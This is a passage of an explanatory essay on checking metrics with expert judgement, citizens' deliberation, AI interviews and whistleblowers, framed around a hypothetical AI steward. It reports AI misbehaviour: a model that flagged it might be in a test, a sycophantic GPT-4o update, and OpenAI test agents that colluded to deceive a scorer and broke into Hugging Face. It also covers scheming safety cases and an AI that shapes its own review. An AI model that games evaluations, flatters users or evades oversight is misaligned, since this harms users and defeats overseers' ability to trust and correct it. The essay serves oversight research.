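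In 2026 this began to limit what outside testers could conclude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared for governments by an international panel of experts, noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. That January, Apollo examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no flagrant misconduct. But the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought the results gave little evidence either way about its alignment (whether its aims match what its developers intend) without substantial further experiments.

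## Expert judgement: when it adds to the numbers and when it makes decisions worse

Ofsted's inspectors noticed things about English schools that test scores did not show. But a reviewer also has to decide what an observation means and whether it outweighs the figures. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the mid-twentieth century, and have seldom found that the experts did better.

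### The broken-leg case

The best-known argument for letting a person overrule a formula is in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the American clinical psychologist Paul Meehl. Suppose a formula based on many people's habits predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home. Broken legs are so rare that the people who built the formula may never have seen one in their data, so they had no reason to include them.

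The strongest reason to keep a judge behind a metric is that a person can see the importance of a fact that nobody thought to list. A steward's dashboard might show that fewer people in a town are asking for help with housing. This usually means that fewer people need it, but a local social worker might know that they have stopped asking because they expect to get nothing.

Meehl thought experts should rarely overrule formulas. His broken-leg example works because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and because a broken leg makes a trip to the cinema very unlikely. Many hunches seem just as compelling to the person who has them but are much less reliable. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct.

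Overruling a good formula is risky. Suppose a formula answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. An expert who reverses ten of its answers at random will, on average, spoil eight correct answers and fix two wrong ones. To improve on the formula, the expert has to pick out cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, even though it is wrong only a fifth of the time overall.

A reviewer of a steward could be useful with less accuracy than this, because a warning can start an inquiry without reversing any decision. If finding a real problem saves 20 times the resources an inquiry uses, inquiries are worthwhile as long as more than one warning in 20 is justified. This assumes that an inquiry can establish whether a warning is justified, and that people still take warnings seriously after 19 false alarms.

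### Clinical and mechanical prediction

Researchers call a prediction *clinical* when a person weighs the information in their head, and *mechanical* when a fixed rule combines it. The rule can be as simple as a weighted sum. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in his book that compared the two, and the rules did better in almost every case, even though the clinicians often had more information.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) was for many years the largest comparison of human judgement with mechanical methods. It covers 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, in which both predicted the same outcomes, such as college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies and the human judges in eight, with no real difference in the other 65, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*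 (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Grove and colleagues put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10%. They also found that the human judges did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which is a concern for qualitative review because it relies heavily on interviews.

People are often less accurate than formulas partly because they may judge the same case differently the second time they see it, while a formula always gives the same answer. Kahneman and Klein describe a demonstration of this by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated how that person weighed the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

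This suggests that review could be improved by learning how good reviewers weigh evidence and then applying their weights consistently. England's hospital regulator did something similar when it chose its new indicators. But a formula built this way uses only the information someone chose to include, so it would not account for an unexpected fact like the broken leg.

Another limit is that the studies can compare experts with formulas only when there is a recorded outcome to check them against, such as a grade or an independent diagnosis. They show that experts are usually no better than formulas at predicting such outcomes, but not whether experts can notice a change in a value that nobody measures. Still, an expert who judges psychiatric patients inconsistently will probably not be consistent about something vaguer, such as whether people still run their own lives.

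### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In most of these studies, experts competed against a formula, whereas a reviewer with a dashboard can see the numbers and has to decide whether to override them. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied managers in roughly that position at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms bought an online test that asked applicants about their technical skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow or red (lowest), based on which answers had correlated with success in the job. The firms encouraged their recruiting managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

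The main outcome was how long new employees stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, even though the firms had paid for several weeks of training. Locations adopted the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could estimate its effect while allowing for lasting differences between locations and changes over time. In their data on nearly 266,000 hires, employees hired with the help of the test stayed just over 25% longer.

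The researchers then looked at what happened when managers went against the test. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every better-rated applicant left unhired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. If five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, a manager who hires one green and one yellow has passed over four greens for the yellow, which makes four exceptions. The maximum is 16, because a manager who hired both reds would have passed over eight better-rated applicants for each. The first manager's exception rate is therefore 4 out of 16, or 25%. The average in the study was 22%.

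Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner, which suggests that they weren't overruling it only when they knew better. When the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, employees stayed about 6% less long, even after the researchers compared managers at the same location and adjusted for differences in their applicants. The researchers also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed roughly 12% longer. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was 4%, which was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

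No one randomly assigned managers to follow or ignore the test. The data also did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error was less likely. Bad judgement by managers is therefore a good explanation, though not the only possible one.

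How long employees stay is also an indicator, one the test's makers promised to improve. Some managers may have wanted something else. Hoffman and colleagues checked one possibility, that managers were choosing more productive people who happened to leave sooner. They found no sign of this in output figures for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. But a manager who hired an applicant rated yellow because the applicant badly needed a job would look mistaken on both tenure and output, while acting on a value the firm did not record.

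The researchers also warn that managers' private knowledge may be more useful in jobs that require more skill. They cite work by Li and Agha on scientific funding, which found that expert reviewers supplied information about the quality of proposals that applicants' CVs and other metrics did not. The managers in the hiring study also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to find out when they had been wrong.

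### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman was famous for his research on errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They wrote their paper together expecting to disagree, but found that they mostly agreed. Both saw intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds an experienced person of patterns they have met before, and the answer comes to mind without deliberate reasoning.

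Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition can develop only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Their example is nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. When researchers asked them about particular cases, they identified a set of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

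The nurses met both conditions, because infection has early signs and they soon found out whether a baby was ill. A stock trader may work just as hard but has few reliable signs of which shares will rise, since prices already reflect public information. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was probably giving them the disease, and each new case made him more confident in his judgement.

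Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless, yet he still felt that he understood each candidate. People tend to be confident when their information fits together, even if it is weak or repetitive. A panel of experts who had read ten consistent accounts of life under a steward might feel very sure of its verdict, even if all ten came from the same source.

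### Can anyone be an expert on a whole society?

People asked to judge whether a society is going in the right direction would have trouble meeting either condition. Kahneman and Klein give long-term political forecasting as an example of a task where the environment offers almost no usable cues. They rely on Philip Tetlock's 2005 research, which found that highly educated and experienced experts were no better at this than untrained newspaper readers.

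But a reviewer of a steward may not need to forecast anything. Neth's cautious policy of stopping when things seem to be getting worse requires judging the present, which is easier than predicting the next 30 years. The nurses, too, were mainly recognising an illness that had already begun. If a loss of self-direction has early signs, an attentive person could in principle learn to recognise them.

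Feedback is the harder condition to meet. A neonatal nurse sees many babies and learns within days which of them were ill, but a reviewer would have one society, one steward and perhaps a few decades. No test would establish afterwards whether people had really lost control of their lives in the fifth year, and historians might still disagree about it decades later. The steward might also supply the information reviewers used to check their earlier warnings. Like the typhoid doctor, they could then become more confident as their judgement got worse.

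People can more realistically become expert in particular parts of a society. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A teacher could judge whether pupils are learning to argue for themselves, and a ward sister could judge whether nurses still have time to talk to patients. Both see many cases and often learn quickly when they have misread one, so each could give a credible warning about their own field. But no one has had much practice in combining such warnings into a judgement of the whole society, which people would need to decide whether to stop a steward.

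Formulas do not solve this problem, even though research on clinical prediction gives people good reason to doubt their experts. Kahneman and Klein note that replacing a person with an algorithm requires confidence that its list of variables is adequate, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions unlikely to change enough to make the algorithm obsolete. A society newly under a steward would have few similar cases, and if a value is unmeasured, there is by definition no measure of the outcome.

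Experts can still be useful if they look for anomalies and leave the overall verdict to someone else. According to Kahneman and Klein, one mark of real expertise is recognising that a case fits no familiar pattern and needs a closer look. The observer in Meehl's example does this too. Such warnings could start inquiries, where a fairly high rate of false alarms is tolerable.

### OpenAI's testers and the GPT-4o update

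AI companies already weigh expert impressions against numbers when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where the company gave the numbers too much weight. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

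Before release, OpenAI had run automated tests of the model and given the update to a small group of users, whose ratings and usage it tracked. Both sets of results looked good. The company also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, a practice it informally called "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision and said the testers had picked up on something its metrics had not shown.

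The users' approval was a particularly weak reason for going ahead. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A flattering model would tend to do well in a test of what users liked, whereas the testers' impressions were at least a different sort of evidence.

But the testers had not diagnosed the problem. OpenAI says they did not explicitly report sycophancy, a risk the company had discussed for some time, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so it could not easily follow up a vague complaint. OpenAI also does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Without that figure, the case is good evidence that an expert's unease deserves investigation,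 but only weak evidence that it should usually determine whether an update is released.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over qualitative concerns, even when the metrics looked good. The testers had information that the metrics lacked, and their judgement was roughly right, but it had no effect on the decision, so their review did not work as a backstop. The bad decision was easy to reverse because the company still had the previous model and people noticed the problem within days. A steward's mistakes about unmeasured values could take years to show.

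### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both to understand its own situation and to match the most skilled humans at acting covertly, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

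In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined this argument, with six reviewers each spending about one day a week on it for three months. The reviewers found that the claim about covert ability depended on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had described its support for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples, only a short passage saying that oversight of employees had historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company. They called this an intuitive analogy rather than real evidence.

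They also offered counterexamples. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In each case one bad change got through the usual checks without any need for stealth. These cases show that a single change can cause enormous damage before any overseer reacts, which is enough to put the premise in doubt. Because they were accidents, they don't show that someone could carry out a long secret plan under the same oversight.

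The reviewers also doubted that we can learn much about overseeing AI from overseeing employees. AI systems can work faster than people, make the same mistake in many places at once, and produce more than anyone can read. Human overseers get tired, ignore frequent alarms and trust automated systems too readily. All of these problems would apply even more strongly to a steward.

This review shows what expert judgement can add to scores. The reviewers read the argument closely and saw that its premise about human overseers had little support, which more tests of the model would not have revealed. They had set out to show that the system was unsafe, which they saw as a way to offset the developer's bias. In some parts of the work, each reviewer formed a view alone before the group discussed it, so that they would not simply follow one another. Kahneman and Klein recommend a related exercise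 for project teams, the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed disastrously and write down why.

Reviewers who look for faults tend to find them, so the number of faults matters less than whether each one is valid. Barrett and colleagues also praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its argument, and were unsure whether DeepMind had used it to decide on release or meant it only as research. Their central complaint does not depend on which it was, since readers can check whether the evidence for the premise is there.

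### Reading what the agents wrote

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated how the agents had behaved and read many of their transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for days to deceive the program that scored the test. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the findings by the company noze, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to find out how that program worked.

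This account of the agents' motives does not appear in any score. A score records at most whether an agent completed a task, and it would have been good if the deception had worked. To learn what the agents had been trying to do, someone had to read their messages to one another and piece together an explanation.

That sort of reading is also easier to get wrong than a score. noze notes that some of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. Even a genuine transcript may not show why an AI system acted as it did, because the system's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its behaviour. The investigators' account is more convincing when it fits what the agents did. Someone reading a steward's explanations of its own policies would need a similar check against records the steward did not produce.

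### How experts lose the skill to judge

Expert review also depends on reviewers keeping their skills, which takes practice. People get less practice when they hand a task to a machine. Kahneman and Klein note evidence that operators become more passive and less watchful when an algorithm is in charge.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) suggests that doctors can lose skill quickly once they start using AI. The study covered four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to help doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera). It compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%)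 after. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The natural explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it, but this was an observational study, and other things may have changed at the same time. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in that period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. A stronger study would assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then test both groups unaided. It would be unwise to rely on the size of the drop until other centres find the same thing.

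If the effect is real, occasional practice is not enough to prevent it, because the doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly feared that heavy use of automation was weakening pilots' skills, and it encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand more often.

With a steward, the problem would get worse over time. In the first years after a handover, many officials, doctors and judges would remember making the decisions themselves and could tell when something looked odd. Their successors would only have watched the steward decide, so they would have had little chance to learn from their own mistakes. A society could try to preserve the skill by leaving some towns or services under human management. This would also let reviewers compare the steward's results with human ones, but people in those places would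 get worse decisions if the steward really was better.

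## Public deliberation and interviews, and what changes when an AI runs them

A ward sister can say whether nurses still have time to talk to patients, but she has no special authority on how much of that time people would give up for shorter queues, because that depends on what they value. Some governments put such questions to a *citizens' assembly*, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who study an issue, question witnesses and recommend what to do. A *deliberative poll* is similar but ends with a private questionnaire instead of a joint recommendation.

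### How a deliberation works

Organisers choose a question and draw a random sample of the public, usually adjusted to resemble the population. They prepare briefing papers with the arguments for and against each option, and in a deliberative poll an advisory committee with differing views checks these for balance. Participants discuss the options in small groups, where a moderator keeps the talk civil and tries to get every argument aired. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree. At the end, the members of an assembly settle on recommendations, while participants in a deliberative poll answer the same questions they answered before the event.

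*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) notes that citizens' juries have up to about two dozen members, while an assembly in British Columbia had about 160 and met over successive weekends. Participants in all these formats have more reason to think hard than in an ordinary survey. Someone whose opinion is one among millions gains little by studying an issue, but in a group of a dozen they have to explain themselves to people who disagree.

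Public consultation can show that people reject an indicator. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an American system for allocating donated kidneys that considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. People asked whether maximising years of life was unfair to the old and whether it ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and others, a new formula weighed ten factors. By this account the process took 20 years, which would be far too slow for a safeguard behind metrics.

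### America in One Room

America in One Room is one of the best-measured deliberative polls. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They met in groups of about 13 and rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants and a comparison group of 844 voters who answered the same questions but did not attend.

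Republicans and Democrats were sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals at the start. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of these and slightly further apart on a few, such as the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in renewable energy. The table gives some of the largest changes.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
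| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Republican participants also came to feel warmer towards Democrats. Their average rating of Democrats on a warmth scale rose from 20.2 to 34.6, while in the comparison group it fell from 19.5 to 19.1. The difference between the two changes gives an effect of about 15 points. National news can't explain it, since both groups lived through the same weeks. The effect on the whole public could be smaller, though, because people willing to fly to Dallas for a weekend of political discussion may be more open to other views than most.

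For someone reviewing a steward, the most useful result may be which opinions changed and which didn't. Democrats who had rated the savings bond 10 out of 10 gave it an average of 4.6 after the weekend. Those who had given 10 to DACA, a programme protecting people brought to the country illegally as children, still gave it 9.8. An ordinary survey would have put both groups at the top of the scale, without showing that support for DACA would last through two days of hearing about costs and objections while support for the bond would not. An assembly could similarly ask whether people would accept less say over where they live in return for two more years of life, and see whether those who refuse still do so after hearing the arguments. They might also keep refusing because nobody at the event made a good case for accepting.

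Opinion change shows that the weekend affected people, but not that it improved their judgement. Skilful propaganda could also change minds, and could bring two parties together by fooling both. Better evidence comes from what participants took into account. Democrats worried about the cost of new programmes given the national debt, and about imposing one minimum wage on regions with different conditions. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and brought their experiences into the discussion. This information came from the participants, not the organisers, so a deliberation can be an independent source of information.

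The changes in policy views did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that participants had moved most of the way back by July 2020, and that the remaining effect seemed to vanish when they compared participants with the other group. They argue that this does not matter for public consultation, whose purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence of using a deliberative poll to advise on a particular decision, but it also means the advice depends heavily on what people heard that weekend, and therefore on whoever arranged it.

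One effect did last a year, at which point participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with about 4 in the comparison group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. A large partisan difference followed the weekend even though the organisers had tried hard to keep it balanced, so reviewers of a steward should expect that a deliberation can have effects nobody planned.

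### Who controls the process

Whoever draws the sample decides whose experience can enter the discussion. America in One Room included only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part in the weekend's discussion of their future. A steward that kept the population register could leave out people it had treated badly, and the sample might still match the census on age, sex and region.

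The choice of topics can push the overall result in either direction. On average, participants in Dallas moved to the right on the economy and to the left in the other four areas, so a weekend devoted to economics would have shown only a shift to the right. The organisers took most of their topics from a survey of what the public wanted candidates to discuss. A steward that set the questions could ask an assembly how to spend the housing budget without raising whether people still choose where they live.

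Briefings have been tested more directly. Spiro (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, compared people who read slanted AI summaries on four publicly debated topics with people who read none. Readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies ended up closer to the slant of the summary they had seen. By contrast, Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only information, without discussion, barely changed their views. These findings are compatible, because information for a deliberative poll is meant to be balanced. Nobody in either case tested whether the effect of a slant lasts through a weekend of discussion. It might, because moderators use the briefing's arguments as their agenda, so an omitted argument comes up only if a participant thinks of it.

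There is less evidence on witnesses. America in One Room always used experts with opposing views, so its results can't show how much a one-sided panel would have mattered. Participants had some protection because they wrote the questions themselves and could send other questions to neutral fact-checkers during the event. Under a steward, the experts would also need sources of their own, since experts who disagree about policy can still rely on the same misleading data.

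In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is good evidence that moderators didn't apply crude pressure, but people may not notice subtler influence.

Whoever drafts an assembly's report can also influence its conclusions. Deliberative polls largely avoid this problem because they count every participant's answers directly. Even a clear report from an assembly may change nothing. British Columbia's assembly recommended a new voting system in 2004, and 57.7% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year. The government had required 60%, so the province kept the old system.

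### The Habermas Machine

AI could take over nearly all of these roles. *Agora* (2026) cites McKinney, who identifies eleven possible uses of AI in a citizens' assembly, from helping to set the agenda to writing consensus statements. The best-known experiments are on writing consensus statements. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to find statements that people with different views could endorse.

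In the system Tessler and colleagues describe, each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, based on what that member wrote. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group one or more of the winners. Members rank these statements and criticise the top one. The system uses their criticisms to write new versions, and members rank the new versions.

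In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study of 5,734 participants, people rated the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those written by human mediators. They preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. This is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. The human mediators were also other participants, not professionals. The AI had a clearer advantage in speed, taking seconds where people took minutes. Disagreement fell in groups that used the AI, but not in groups that discussed the question without a mediator.

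These experiments give little evidence that AI mediation silences minorities. The AI and human statements did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority position. The system's first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and its revised statements gave minority views more weight than that.

Even proportional weight could be a problem in a review of a steward. Suppose 95 residents of a town are content and five describe a serious harm that only they have suffered. A statement written to win the widest agreement might mention the five in half a sentence, although their testimony is the most important the reviewers could hear. A backstop mainly needs to find out what has gone wrong, so it needs common ground less than an assembly deciding on a voting age does.

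*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts two related objections. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and Palomo Hernández points out that the system's target, training data and voting rule all reflect choices about what deliberation should achieve. Tessler and colleagues accept that such choices exist but see the voting rule as an advantage, because designers can openly change it, for instance to give minorities more influence. That openness helps only if the steward is someone other than the designer.

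### AI as facilitator

A facilitator has more chances to influence a discussion than a system that only drafts statements. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed by text how to divide money among charities. Their answers helped decide where a real $7,200 went. In the larger experiment, every group held one discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised what people had said, and one with an AI that followed a set of principles, for instance by asking for reasons when people agreed too quickly. Each discussion lasted at most five minutes.

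Neither AI significantly increased agreement, though most groups already agreed so closely that there was little room to improve. But both shifted money away from the Global Fund for Women, which received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based AI than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers had not asked the AIs to favour or oppose any charity. From the transcripts, they suspect the AIs kept restating splits that people had proposed, which could make an unusual suggestion look like a serious starting point.

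Participants preferred having an AI facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but people's message counts were just as uneven as without one. Parisi and colleagues also report that participants trusted the process more in the same conditions where the AI shifted the results. A high approval rating, like the one the moderators in Dallas received, is therefore weak evidence that a facilitator had no influence.

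The study's analysis of the shifts was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not planned it in advance. Five minutes of typing is also very different from a weekend of talk. The study had no human facilitators for comparison, so it can't show that people would have steered the groups less.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes an experiment that did include human facilitators. The AI mainly affected which information entered the discussion and had little effect on what the group did with it. Participants appreciated its help in organising information but found it more distracting than a human facilitator, perhaps because its messages were much longer. If the same held for a steward, its facilitator could influence an assembly by choosing which facts to raise, without arguing for anything.

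### Lost minority views in AI summaries

A large consultation may collect thousands of comments, and officials often read only a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models write such summaries. The researchers collected Americans' opinions on ten questions, had the models summarise them, and scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person's opinion.

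For each of two questions, the researchers gathered 1,000 opinions and asked people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The summaries were worse at representing people who said yes. The gap reached 0.08 for some models on the tariffs question and was about 0.02 on the question of how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst models' overall scores differed by about 0.07. The researchers also used software to identify opinions with unusual content and found average gaps of 0.03 to 0.04. When they picked opinions at random, the gap almost disappeared.

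The people who felt outnumbered were mostly not the people with unusual opinions. Those who felt outnumbered often wrote hesitantly, even when others had said much the same. Those with unusual opinions often didn't know their opinions were unusual. One person, for example, supported tariffs because they restarted conversations about race. Both kinds of comment matter for a backstop. The hesitant person may have noticed a loss that they can't yet describe, and an unusual comment may contain a fact that nobody thought to list, like Meehl's broken leg.

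The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers scored these summaries with a specially trained model whose ratings matched people's only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48). They also did not test human summarisers, who leave things out too. The AIs muted unusual opinions here, but in the charity experiment they seem to have amplified unusual suggestions. Reviewers therefore can't correct an AI's summary by assuming that it always favours the majority, and would have to go back to some of the original comments.

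### AI in place of participants

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability in which an AI tool listened to the discussion and simulated the views of missing groups. Students and facilitators said it raised perspectives they had not considered, though its contributions were sometimes too general. Such a tool can help a group notice objections it might have overlooked, but it can't report what has recently happened to the people who are absent.

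*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that AI mediators can already handle thousands of opinions, while people still have to find time to read and reply. Using such representatives to review a steward would save people time but defeat the purpose of including them, which is that they may know something the AI does not.

AI may also affect who turns up. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. The effect was strongest among people already sceptical of AI. If real invitations have the same effect, an assembly run by a steward would lose many of the people who trust the steward least, so its verdict on the steward would be too favourable even if every session were fair.

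### Interviews conducted by the system under study

An AI can also interview people one at a time. Anthropic built a tool that does this using its model Claude, and first tried it on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025, it used the tool to ask Claude users what they wanted from AI and what they feared. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people took part in seven days. They came from 159 countries and used 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

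Claude also helped with the analysis. Anthropic says the tool identifies common themes and picks illustrative quotations, and that researchers check and interpret the results. Claude sorted the answers about what people most wanted from AI into categories. So the system people were discussing also interviewed them and was among the first to process their answers.

This arrangement could distort the findings even if nobody intends to deceive. Only Claude users took part, so the interviews left out people who had given up on it or refused to try it. The interviewer also chooses which remarks to follow up, and if it asks for details about a success but moves on after a complaint, the success will make the better quotation. Sorting the answers takes judgement too, because someone who says that an AI is the only one they talk to might be describing comfort or isolation, and a single label would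 hide one of them.

None of this shows that Claude slanted the interviews, and Anthropic also hears from people in other ways. Its *Hard questions* mentions a survey of 52,000 Americans and dozens of in-person focus groups. Only 15% of those surveyed said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and Anthropic published this result although it is unflattering to the company. But Anthropic commissioned all of this research.

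The practical case for AI interviewers is still strong. A person doing five interviews a day would need more than 70 working years to get through 80,508, and would need interpreters for most of the languages. Without AI, many of these people would never have been interviewed. Fishkin and colleagues note that online deliberative meetings with an automated moderator also avoid the cost of flights and hotels, and Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, ask whether such meetings could spread the benefits of deliberation beyond small samples. However, collecting more opinions doesn't necessarily produce a better account of them. In the study of AI summaries, average quality improved up to about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

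Some people may also be more candid with a machine. One participant in that study wrote that AI gave them a "judgement-free space" to talk about post-traumatic stress. But someone who thought the AI could affect their housing or medical care would have the same reason to keep quiet as a witness questioned by the people in charge. So people's candour about private troubles is poor evidence that they will speak freely about the steward.

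A society could keep much of the benefit by checking a random part of the work. It could randomly assign some participants to human interviewers, or to an AI that the steward did not build or run, and compare their answers with those of the other participants. People outside the steward's control could hold the original recordings and summarise a sample themselves. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI for this work, but also recommends that humans keep oversight of it and that tests measure the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction.

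## Whistleblowers, and what happens when fewer people work inside the system

A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone who might stop it. An assembly or an interviewer usually sees a figure only after other people have compiled it, but whistleblowers know how it was produced. For example, the clerk who typed a date into a hospital's computer knows whether the date was true. An inspector might need weeks to work that out from the records, and sometimes could not work it out at all.

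### Waiting times at the Phoenix veterans' hospital

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. In 2013 it aimed to see patients within 14 days. Senior managers in Phoenix, Arizona, listed short waits among their achievements for the year, which counted towards bonuses and pay rises.

After whistleblowers complained, the VA Office of Inspector General checked the first primary care appointments of a random sample of 226 new patients. The table compares the waits in the VA's data with those in the office's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014).

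| | VA's data | Inspector general's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Patients who waited more than 14 days | 43% | about 84% |

At least a quarter of these patients had received other care from the Phoenix system, for instance in the emergency department, so waiting for a first appointment did not always mean going without a doctor's care.

Most of the difference came from the time between a veteran's request and the day staff created the appointment. The VA did not start counting a patient's wait until staff had either booked an appointment or added the patient to the official waiting list, and the inspectors found 1,700 veterans for whom staff had done neither. About 400 of these were recorded only in screenshots that staff had made when the veterans phoned a helpline.

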